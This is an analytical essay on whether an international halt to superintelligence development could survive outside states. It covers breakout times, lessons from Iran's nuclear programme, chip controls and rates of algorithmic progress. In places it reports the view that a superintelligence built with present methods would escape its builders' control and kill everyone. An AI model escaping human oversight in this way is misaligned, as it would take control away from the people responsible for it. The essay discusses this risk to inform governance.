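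Lifland still wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead.

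## The case that a halt holds only if no outsider can reach superintelligence first

People who expect restraint to collapse and people who think the United States can slow down alone would both resume development if a rival got too close. Researchers at MIRI and others who share their outlook think resuming would be about as dangerous as the rival's progress. They expect a superintelligence built with present methods to escape the control of whoever builds it, so winning the race would not protect anyone. In their view, a halt works only while the halting states can still prevent any outsider from building one.

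### The condition

For a halt to be stable, an outsider's time to superintelligence has to be longer than the halting states' response time:

outsider's time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act

We measure all the times from when the outsider begins its attempt. The time to act ends when the action has worked, which may be long after a government orders it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an outsider needs 24 months to reach superintelligence. The halting states take 6 months to detect the attempt, 3 to decide what to do and 12 to resume, meaning to restart their labs and reach superintelligence themselves. Their response time is 21 months, so they have 3 to spare. If the outsider needs only 16 months, the same response finishes 5 months too late.

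They could instead try to stop the outsider, for instance by cutting off its chips or disabling its data centres. If that took 4 months, the condition would hold again:

| Outsider's time | Action | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Resume (12 months) | 21 months | 3 months to spare |
| 16 months | Resume (12 months) | 21 months | 5 months late |
| 16 months | Stop the outsider (4 months) | 13 months | 3 months to spare |
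| 12 months | Stop the outsider (4 months) | 13 months | 1 month late |

Resuming also becomes less useful the further ahead the outsider is, because the halting states must do all their remaining work before the outsider reaches superintelligence. Suppose they stopped with a year's work left, measured at the outsider's speed. If the outsider also has a year left when they restart, they need to be only slightly faster. If it has six months left, they need to be more than twice as fast, and if it has three months left, more than four times as fast. Under the square-root rule implied by Parrack's estimate, going four times as fast takes sixteen times the research compute. An outsider whose AI already did much of its research would be even harder to catch.

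The halting states don't have to make up this lost ground to stop an outsider, but delay makes stopping one harder too. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control who runs AI as well as who trains it. If they attacked the data centre where an outsider trained its model, copies might survive elsewhere.

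MIRI's draft treaty gives a member under suspicion five days to explain itself, and the member must admit inspectors within 24 hours once the treaty's council calls for an inspection. A state outside the treaty has agreed to neither deadline. Members have to find out what it is doing through their own intelligence services, and the draft only encourages them to cooperate on this. The six months for detection in the example could therefore be much shorter for a member that cheats than for a state outside the coalition.

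### How much time a partial halt might buy

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. Their draft therefore covers every country.

Both estimates are for reaching the present frontier, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. An outsider would therefore need longer than six months or two years, by some unknown amount. This makes the condition easier to meet than the estimates suggest, but a halt by the United States alone would still not meet it. In an essay on countries that refuse to join, MIRI argues that the country in second place would catch up and then carry on as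 before.

The halting states also have to meet the condition for as long as the halt lasts, which MIRI thinks could be decades. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, begins with Phase 0, a set of measures that should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years if governments carry them out correctly. Phase 1 creates international institutions strong enough to survive geopolitical rivalry and rogue development by states or other groups. In Phase 2, scientists work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

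ControlAI and MIRI agree that a halt must bind everyone, but they address outsiders at different stages. MIRI's draft includes measures against states that stay out, starting with export controls on chips. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* leaves rogue states mainly to Phase 1. This order is awkward because one determined outsider could break Phase 0's 20-year promise before the institutions meant to deal with it were working.

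Twenty years is a long time to go without a single failure. If an outsider had a 2% chance each year of reaching superintelligence before anyone could stop it, the chance of at least one success in 20 years would be

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

The halting states would have to hold the yearly chance to about half a percent to keep the total below 10%. Nobody knows the real yearly chance, but these illustrative figures show why supporters of a long halt emphasize enforcement so much.

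### Resuming or stopping the rival

In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), who helped write the draft, argues that nuclear weapons give a state an advantage over its opponents, whereas a state would gain nothing from a misaligned superintelligence because it would kill everyone, including its owner. If that is right, a rival's progress gives the halting states a strong reason to stop the rival, but no reason to build the same thing.

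The earlier example of a government deciding whether to resume can be extended to include this option. Keep the same invented numbers (a loss of 100 if humanity loses control, 50 if the rival keeps control of its system), and suppose that stopping the rival would cut its chance of success from 40% to 10%, just as resuming would, but without the 60% chance that the halting state builds a superintelligence of its own. The expected losses are then:

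| Chance that either system escapes control | Stay halted | Resume | Stop the rival, before the cost of conflict | Highest cost of conflict worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 40% | 28 | 31 | 7 | 21 |
| 100% | 40 | 70 | 10 | 30 |

A government that sees only a 10% chance of AI escaping control should resume development unless it can stop the rival with harm below 6. At 40%, staying halted is better than resuming. A government certain that nobody could keep control should never resume, but the same belief could justify a war almost a third as bad as humanity's permanent loss of control. This result depends on the attempt to stop the rival working well. If the attempt lowered the rival's chance of reaching superintelligence only from 40% to 30%, even the most pessimistic government should accept a conflict only if its harm were no more than 10.

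MIRI's researchers accept that force may be necessary. As a last resort, their draft agreement lets any member sabotage or destroy the chips and facilities of a state that is trying to build superintelligence, even if that state never signed. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and argues that saving humanity could justify limited military action, or even a war if the other state chose to escalate.

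They don't claim that every government would choose this over racing. In its essay on partial adoption, MIRI concedes that states with their own computing hardware might leave the agreement and "join the race instead" if they are unsure that they can stop an outsider. Scher and colleagues likewise expect that leaders might weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. MIRI doesn't recommend that leaders do this, but the possibility brings the view closer to the case that restraint cannot last. A halt could end because a few leaders think that they would keep control, even if most of their experts disagree.

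### Whether governments would share the belief

People who are nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone have the strongest reason to stop a rival from building it, but few governments talk as if they believe this. NIPP, an American security think tank, holds that a great power will need its own cutting-edge AI for economic and military reasons. It expects international rules to do little to calm the rivalry with China and to hurt the United States more than China, because it believes China takes the benefits of agreements and avoids the obligations. The American administration's position in 2026 is similar.

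Yudkowsky and Soares reply that anyone who imagines a country defying a ban is imagining leaders who don't understand the danger. Such leaders might think that superintelligence has a 95% chance of bringing its maker wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and some might take that bet. If they understood that the odds were far worse, they would want the ban as much as anyone. The reply makes sense if the odds are that bad, but the difficulty then becomes persuading governments of something that many AI researchers doubt.

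MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) doesn't rely on everyone agreeing. In one scenario, either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Other states and companies range from supportive to hostile, and a few of the hostile ones want the power badly enough to ignore the risk. The essay compares a halt to wartime alliances between enemies, such as Athens and Sparta joining forces against Persia, and the Chinese Communists and Nationalists suspending their civil war to fight Japan. The United States spent more than 40% of its annual output on the Second World War at its peak, which shows that states will spend heavily when they feel threatened enough.

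These alliances give some reason to expect rivals to cooperate once they agree on a threat, but in each case the threat was a visible army. MIRI concedes that a critic could call the threat from superintelligence unclear, but expects it to become clearer with time. That may not happen soon enough. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, an online essay, argues that people will probably recognise only in hindsight when AI became decisive. If so, the halting states can't be sure how long they have before the outsider reaches superintelligence. Some would want to strike early to be safe, others would refuse to act on such uncertain evidence, and their disagreement would delay a decision.

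### Whether threats would work

An outsider has little reason to try to build superintelligence if it believes the halting states will stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom announcing that they would treat any such attempt as a threat to their lives. They argue that even a leader who thought the six leaders were wrong would probably not want to test them.

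MIRI's own writing is less consistent on deterrence. Scher and colleagues call it "core to the effectiveness of the agreement", whereas *The Coalition* argues that some powerful actors can't be deterred, or at least that cautious states will fear they can't be. The essay proposes making it impossible to build superintelligence. This is a more demanding standard for a stable halt, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, but if it fails, the halting states need enough time to disable the project before it reaches superintelligence.

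How credible a threat is depends on who the outsider is. The precedents Scher and colleagues cite include the 2010 cyberattack, reportedly by the United States and Israel, that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges; the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025; and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building them. An attack on data centres in China would risk nuclear war, and a Chinese leader might reasonably doubt that Washington would take that risk.

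The draft adds to the doubt by leaving action optional. MIRI explains that members don't have to enforce the ban on states outside the agreement, only "assist, or not impede" reasonable efforts by others. This makes joining easier, since a small country isn't promising to fight anyone, but every member could wait for another to take the risk.

Sabotage short of war might be easier to threaten. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier research agenda by Barnett and Scher at MIRI, considers a world in which countries slow each other's AI projects this way without a treaty. That world would be stable only if states could see into rival projects and interfere with them. Both are probably feasible while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Security at the projects would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the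 models but weak enough for rival governments to get in. The agenda rates the risk of war higher in this world than under an agreed halt.

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for a RAND project, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. This approach could make an outsider less afraid of the halting states. But if the outsider refused restraint anyway, those states would still have to decide whether to stop it.

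### How many countries have to join

If one superintelligence anywhere is enough to kill everyone, one uncooperative country could be enough to defeat a halt. MIRI says that membership of a halt treaty should ideally match or exceed that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined that treaty, built nuclear weapons, and so did North Korea, which left it. Most people consider the treaty a success because it kept the number of nuclear-armed states small. But Scher and colleagues write that even a single superintelligence would be comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. So an AI treaty that held as well as the nuclear one could still fail. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal for a broader treaty, would let a core group adopt its rules first but would eventually apply them to everyone,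 so that no country develops AI that puts the rest of humanity at unacceptable risk.

Every country that stays out makes membership more burdensome for the rest. MIRI points out that members have to pay to monitor that country, and that researchers may move there or members may secretly place forbidden work there. Companies in that country can also undercut firms that follow the rules, which gives those firms a reason to lobby against joining.

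MIRI argues that a coalition needs control of the chips more than it needs every country to join. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. Scher guesses in his talk that about three factories make all the processors, so inspectors could track everything that leaves them. If the United States, China and their close allies were all in the coalition, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for any other country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

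An outsider would keep the chips it already owned but could not replace them as they wore out or became obsolete. It could not easily rent more either, since the coalition would check how its own data centres were used. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or take part in banned research anywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and think that a few hundred of them are critical to frontier work. That is few enough to watch. MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for an outsider to hire.

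Countries would also have reasons to join. MIRI proposes letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted AI, helping poorer countries with the costs, and banning imports of AI services from states that stay out. A companion proposal by eva b, for a coalition that starts small, would increase the penalties in stages, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation.

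This is a good argument about most countries. A state with few chips and no way to make more would need a long time to reach superintelligence, perhaps long enough for even a slow coalition to respond. MIRI accepts that better algorithms could eventually make up for the missing chips, but it expects this to take a poorly equipped country many years.

The argument doesn't apply to a halt without China. MIRI considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join, and its plan assumes that the United States and China both join early. If China stayed out, the coalition could restrict China's imports, but China would keep its existing data centres and its growing chip industry. It would start perhaps six months behind the frontier and would have nuclear weapons to deter anyone from stopping it.

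## Breakout time, or how long an outsider would need

The danger China would pose to a halt it hadn't joined depends on how quickly it could build superintelligence if it tried as hard as it could. Nuclear experts call the equivalent interval breakout time, and they can estimate it fairly well for uranium. Writers on AI governance have borrowed the idea.

### How the measure works for uranium

In nuclear policy, breakout time is usually the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. Analysts often take that amount to be 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). Natural uranium contains 0.7% U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a weapon needs about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas at high speed.

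Experts measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The Washington Institute, a think tank, puts the work needed for one bomb at about 5,000 SWU, starting from natural uranium. At one point before the 2015 agreement, Iran had about 9,000 working centrifuges of its oldest type, each able to do up to 1 SWU a year:

5,000 ÷ 9,000 ≈ 0.56 years, or between six and seven months

Iran also had a stock of uranium enriched to 3.5%. If it had fed that into the centrifuges instead, it would have needed only three months, because part of the enrichment was already done.

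The 2015 agreement between Iran and six other powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, allowed Iran to enrich with no more than 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas, enriched to at most 3.67%. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains that the American negotiators had instructions to lengthen breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. The limits fit that target well, since 5,060 centrifuges at 1 SWU a year each do 5,000 SWU in almost exactly a year. The permitted stock would have saved Iran some of this work, but many of its centrifuges performed below 1 SWU. Negotiators could have reached the same breakout time by allowing more uranium and fewer centrifuges.

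A year was meant to be long enough for other countries to notice and respond. JINSA (2022), a think tank critical of the agreement, thought less than two months might be too short.

The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step. Albright and Burkhard, in *Iranian breakout estimates and enriched uranium stocks*, calculated the effect in early 2020, and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) collects the later American estimates:

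| Date | Estimated breakout time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of 2013 | 2–3 months | Arms Control Association |
| While Iran kept to the 2015 agreement | About 12 months | Arms Control Association |
| February 2020 | 3.8 months (range 3.1–4.6) | Albright and Burkhard |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | As little as one week | Congressional Research Service |
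| May 2025 | Probably less than one week | Congressional Research Service |

American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025 damaged the enrichment sites, international inspectors left, and the present figure is unclear.

State Department officials said that even if Iran had fully complied with the old limits again, its breakout time would not have returned to a full year, because its engineers had learned to run better centrifuges. A late agreement with an AI outsider would have the same weakness, because inspectors could remove its chips but its researchers would still remember the methods they discovered before it joined.

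The Iranian figures also covered only the facilities Iran had declared, although American officials thought Iran was more likely to make bomb material in secret ones. They left out the work of turning uranium into a weapon, which American intelligence thought would take about a year and could happen during enrichment. And they measured what Iran could do, not what it had decided to do. By mid-2020 its breakout time had fallen by at least half, yet the Arms Control Association saw no sign that its leaders had moved closer to building a bomb. It warned that people might use a short breakout time to justify a military strike. Halting states could likewise mistake an outsider's ability to build superintelligence for proof that it was trying to.

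### A pause defined by breakout time

A proposal published online in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, would apply the idea to AI. It would limit permitted AI so that a skilled and well-funded team, starting from the best permitted system, would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. It counts AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. Most other plans for a pause set a ceiling on training compute or forbid certain capabilities.

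The three-year target is meant to give slow institutions enough time to react, which might take a year, even if the estimate is badly wrong, as any estimate for AI could be. If governments aim for three years and the real figure is a third of that, they still have a year, whereas the same error with a one-year target would leave them four months.

If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority in charge might also lower the ceiling by ordering everyone to delete the best permitted model and go back to the one before it. If someone released a powerful open-weight model, nobody could recall it, so the authority would instead reduce the number of chips each party could hold. Models and chips are interchangeable to some extent, as uranium and centrifuges were for Iran, so a pause that permits a weaker model can permit more chips for the same breakout time.

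By the author's estimates, the target would be hard to meet. The author thought self-improving AI was one to two years away at the pace of September 2026, so freezing development at that point would give two years at best. The author therefore suggests deleting the strongest models, including GPT-6. But deletion can't set anyone back further than the best open-weight models, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind. That would bring the breakout time to about 18 to 32 months, which is less than three years and possibly less than two. The rest would have to come from taking away chips.

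Deletion is also hard to check, because model weights are a file and a state could hide a copy far more easily than a hall of centrifuges. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's researchers likewise consider making countries delete their strongest systems, but concede that verifying this "appears difficult".

The larger problem for a partial halt is that an outsider, unlike Iran, has accepted no limits on its programme. Halting states could lengthen each other's breakout times by agreement, but for China they could do little more than restrict exports, protect their models from theft and estimate how long China would then need. Deleting their best models would keep Chinese spies from stealing them, but it would also leave the halting states with more work to redo if they ever had to resume development.

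### Whether the last stretch goes fastest

Enriched uranium is a better starting material for further enrichment, but it doesn't make the centrifuges work any faster. AI can help researchers build the next AI, so each advance may make the following one quicker. For this reason, the September proposal predicts that going from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous capability will take less time than going from 60% to 80%.

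Suppose the step from 60% to 80% takes eight months and the next takes four, because better AI has doubled the speed of research. A state frozen at 60% is then 12 months from danger, and a state frozen at 80% is 4 months from it. If both steps took eight months, the figures would be 16 and 8. Setting the ceiling one step too high therefore removes two thirds of the breakout time when research accelerates, compared with half when it doesn't.

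Uranium enrichment also gets faster near the end, though for a different reason. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach 90%, because most of the unwanted isotope is gone by then. Physicists can calculate this in advance, but nobody can do the same for AI, and its last stretch might even be slow. If the second-to-last step took 8 months and the final step needed three times as much research, the final step would take 12 months even if AI doubled the speed of research. The proposal gives no measurement that would settle whether the speedup or the added difficulty is stronger. The worry about a fast last stretch is still reasonable, because a halt designed for slow progress would fail badly if progress were fast.

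The shortest estimates assume that AI already does most of the research. In that case, according to MIRI's agenda, breakout times "may be very short, even given limited compute". Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks that some very specific but important changes could conceivably take only hours, minutes or even seconds. For example, a company might switch off a safety feature that had been slowing its efforts to automate AI research. He adds that we don't know yet, and that the most dangerous activities might take months or more.

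*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a more ordinary case, in which a follower six months behind breaks out of a pause and catches up with the leader. This takes 12 months in its main example, or 4.4 months if the follower has as much compute as the leader. In the model, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout is inversely proportional to the catch-up time, so a follower with equal compute requires about 2.7 times as much. In almost every variation, catching up takes less time two years into the pause than at the start, because computing power grows. The 12-month figure happens to match the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up with a halted United States. Both figures are for reaching the leader's present level, which could still be far from superintelligence.

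### How long the chips would need

A single training run is the part of an AI breakout that comes closest to the uranium calculation. Its length is the number of operations it needs divided by the number the chips can perform each second.

In a real training run, an H100 spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. A fair assumption is that it does useful work at 40% of its full speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s then performs 4 × 10^19. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, would take

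5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

The same method gives the other figures in this table:

| Size of run | 16 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2,500 years | 4 years | 145 days | 2 weeks |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 250,000 years | 400 years | 40 years | 4 years |

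At this more realistic speed, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would allow outside monitored facilities would take about five years to complete one forbidden training run, rather than two. A small group with a hidden cluster therefore poses little threat unless its methods are far better than today's. A state with 100,000 chips could finish the same run in several hours.

These times are for one successful training run on chips that work together equally well in clusters of any size. Developers also need compute for experiments, failed runs and post-training, and very large clusters lose more time to communication and broken parts. Better algorithms would shorten all of these times by reducing the operations needed.

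Going well past today's frontier would take a very large cluster. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a group of researchers estimate that an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to train a model significantly beyond the scale of OpenAI's Astra. A cluster of 300,000 H100s would perform about 4 × 10^27 operations in a year. A treaty member would have to hide such a cluster or disguise its purpose, while an outsider could run it openly.

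### Building data centres, and taking them apart

An outsider without a large enough data centre would have to build one. According to Epoch AI figures cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the shortest build time for a frontier data centre so far is about four months, and the shortest planned for one that draws a gigawatt of power is 12 months. Finke uses the four-month figure to recommend how much notice a state should give before leaving an agreement.

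An outsider with 100,000 H100s in storage and enough electricity would need about nine months to build a data centre and complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, if it built as fast as the current record. If the build took 12 months, the total would be about 17 months. The outsider could save some time by starting the run in the first finished halls while builders completed the rest.

Construction time matters less if the outsider already has large data centres. Critics of the Iran agreement complained that Iran could keep about 14,000 centrifuges as spare parts and bring them back into use. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* replies that Iran would need considerable time to install, balance and spin thousands of centrifuges, and that the American estimate of one year took this into account. Chips that serve customers, by contrast, are already installed, powered and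 connected, so their owner could move many of them to training within days if the network between them was fast enough. A state that deploys AI widely could therefore keep a short breakout time without appearing to prepare for breakout.

William Fithian, Wesley Holliday and their co-authors on the Mint article have a plan to remove this shortcut. Under the plan, which Fithian and Holliday describe in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make chips that can only run existing ones. States would phase out the old chips as the new ones arrived. Anyone who wanted to break out would then have to obtain new training chips before starting a run. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

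Scher and colleagues consider a harsher version of the same idea, in which governments dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. They write that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure. Their draft doesn't require this because they want people to keep using the AI they have, and they hope good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules will make up for the shorter breakout time.

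The history of chipmaking supports the long estimate. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. It also describes as speculative the possibility that someone could invent a way to make AI chips without today's enormous factories. A country rebuilding a known process would probably move faster than the original inventors did, since it would know what works and might still employ people who had done it before.

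A decade would leave plenty of time to respond, but to get it, a coalition would have to dismantle the chips and factories of every country that might break out, including China. If China stayed outside the halt, its data centres would keep running, and the relevant breakout times would be those for a state that already has chips.

### Why the arithmetic gives no date

The Iranian calculation worked because people knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needs and how much work it takes to enrich it. The corresponding figures for superintelligence are unknown. Scher and colleagues admit that no one knows what scale of training would produce especially dangerous AI, and they give this as a reason for setting their ceiling low.

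If training a superintelligence took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an outsider with 100,000 H100s could finish the run in 145 days. If it took a hundred times as much, the same chips would need 40 years. Both compute requirements are guesses, and many people would consider a much wider range possible. Present methods might also be insufficient with any amount of compute, in which case an outsider would first have to make one or more scientific discoveries.

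In a breakout to superintelligence, research is more like designing a bomb than enriching uranium. The Arms Control Association says a state can hide the work of building a weapon more easily than enrichment, and that outsiders find its progress harder to measure. Outsiders could tolerate this with Iran because producing the material was probably the most difficult step, and inspectors could watch it. The most difficult step toward superintelligence could be coming up with an idea. Chips would affect how quickly researchers could test ideas, but even if the halting states knew how many chips China had, they might not know how many discoveries its researchers still had to make.

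Forecasts don't narrow the range much. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that automates AI research run from 2028 to 2033. That five-year spread is longer than the breakout time the September proposal aims for. Each median is also only the middle of one person's range, and the forecasters weren't asked about a world in which the leading companies had stopped.

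Halting states could still compare one policy with another. For example, halving an outsider's chips doubles the time a training run takes, however large the run needs to be. They could also work out how soon an outsider could complete a run of a particular size and treat that as the earliest date trouble could start. But they couldn't show that the time left was long enough. If a government needed a year to respond and thought its estimate of the time left might be wrong by a factor of three, it would want an estimate of at least three years before relying on a halt. The September proposal put self-improving AI only one to two years away.

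## How far better algorithms can make up for fewer chips

An outsider with fewer chips than the halting states can still match their frozen models if it learns to use its chips better. The usual measure is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new method halves the operations needed to train a model of a given ability, a developer who adopts it doubles its effective compute with the same chips.

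### Matching a frozen frontier

Suppose the leader's last model took an amount of training compute F, and the outsider can spend only F/R on a single run. Each year the outsider's methods become a times as efficient, and its stock of chips grows by a factor of c. After t years its effective compute is

(F/R) × a^t × c^t

It draws level when this equals F, which gives

t = ln R ÷ (ln a + ln c)

If the outsider gets no more chips, c is 1 and ln c is zero. With R = 9, roughly the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, t = ln 9 ÷ ln 3 = 2 years. Other rates give these times:

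| Yearly gain in efficiency | R = 9, chips constant | R = 9, chips double every year | R = 3.5, chips constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.0 years | 1.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.7 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |
| 60 times | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |

The last column uses the smaller gap between one leading American lab and one Chinese lab. When efficiency improves very fast, a shortage of chips hardly matters. If it improved sixtyfold a year, even an outsider with a hundredth of the leader's compute would catch up in under 14 months.

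All of these times are for matching the halted frontier, not for reaching superintelligence. They hold only if the outsider starts with methods as good as the leader's. If its methods are six months behind, it needs about six months more.

### Where the yearly rates come from

The threefold figure is the oldest and comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper took more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and used a statistical model to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months). The data covered only pre-training, so the estimate leaves out what developers have since gained from post-training.

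A simpler comparison gives a similar rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

The sixfold figure dates from December 2025, when researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind combined 38 tests into a single scale of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first measured how much capability rises with compute when the training method stays the same. They used three families of Meta's Llama models for this, because each family came in several sizes trained in the same way. They then attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better methods. On their scale, capability rises by 0.168 for each unit of ln(compute), and better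 methods added 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain in efficiency is

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimated gain depends heavily on which Llama family the researchers use. Using only Llama 2 gives a fourfold gain, while using only Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain, and the full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The two highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper picks a level of capability, finds the first model to reach it, and tracks the least compute that any model since has needed to match it. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall across capability levels was sixteenfold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was nearly sixtyfold. As a check, the paper compares two Chinese models released seven and a half months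 apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, beat the older Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute.

The individual results vary widely, with one capability level giving a rate of about 30,000 times a year and another about two. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, explained the high numbers. The author reran the analysis without them and got 16 and 44 times a year, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Other objections remain. Developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests, and newer models often do more computation before answering, which saves training compute but uses more each time someone runs them. MIRI's overall guess is twentyfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

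People disagree partly because they are measuring different things. MIRI's researcher measures catch-up, or how fast it gets cheaper to do what somebody has already done. Catch-up can outpace progress at the frontier, since followers know the goal is achievable and can use distillation. Even estimates that seem to agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argues that several well-known estimates of threefold or fourfold gains per year mix the efficiency of training models with the efficiency of running them.

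The catch-up rate applies while an outsider is trying to match a frozen frontier, at least if it can learn from the leader's existing models, but not after it has drawn level. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that distillation lets developers reach a known level with less compute but doesn't by itself take them past it. If superintelligence needed 100 times the effective compute of the frozen frontier, an invented figure, an outsider with a ninth of the frontier's effective compute would have to increase its own 900-fold. With constant chips, that would take 6.2 years if algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year and 3.8 years if it grew sixfold.

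Epoch AI's essay reviews all these estimates and puts the rate at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. If R = 9 and chips stay constant, a tenfold rate means the lead would last a little over 11 months. It would last more than three years at the low end of the interval and less than seven months at the high end, so a government planning a halt on this evidence couldn't tell whether chips alone would protect its lead for even a year.

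### Whether the gains depend on scale

The formula treats chips and algorithms as separate, which may wrongly credit an outsider that has a fixed stock of chips with the full yearly gain in efficiency. Some methods save little computing power on a small training run but a great deal on a large one. If most progress has come from such methods, part of the measured improvement in algorithms was due to bigger computers.

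In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute algorithmic improvements save by training small models and removing improvements from them. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and the savings were about the same at every size. But the advantage of switching from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer behind today's language models grew with scale. A later change in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training data also mattered more at large scale. The researchers extrapolated that all the improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360 at the scale of 2023, with these two changes accounting for 88% of the reduction on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, the total reduction might be only twentyfold.

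This would help halting states. The compute used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year while researchers measured these gains. An outsider without new chips would miss whatever part of the gains came from that growth, so it would take longer to catch up than the table indicates.

IFP estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage is worth about 13 months. The formula gives the same answer if efficiency triples and compute quadruples every year. If efficiency still triples but compute stops growing, the lead becomes two and a half years. Limits on chip exports could therefore extend the halting states' lead by more than a year, provided that the limits worked and the outsider couldn't make its own chips.

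The evidence that algorithmic gains depend on scale is thin, though. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments at tiny scales, extrapolated the trends by several orders of magnitude, and did not test post-training. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress came mainly from running old ideas on bigger machines. Better data more likely explains the improvement.

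Patel and Han measured the contribution of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by training small models with every combination of published training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of only 1.57 a year. At that rate, an outsider with a ninth of the compute would need almost five years to catch up.

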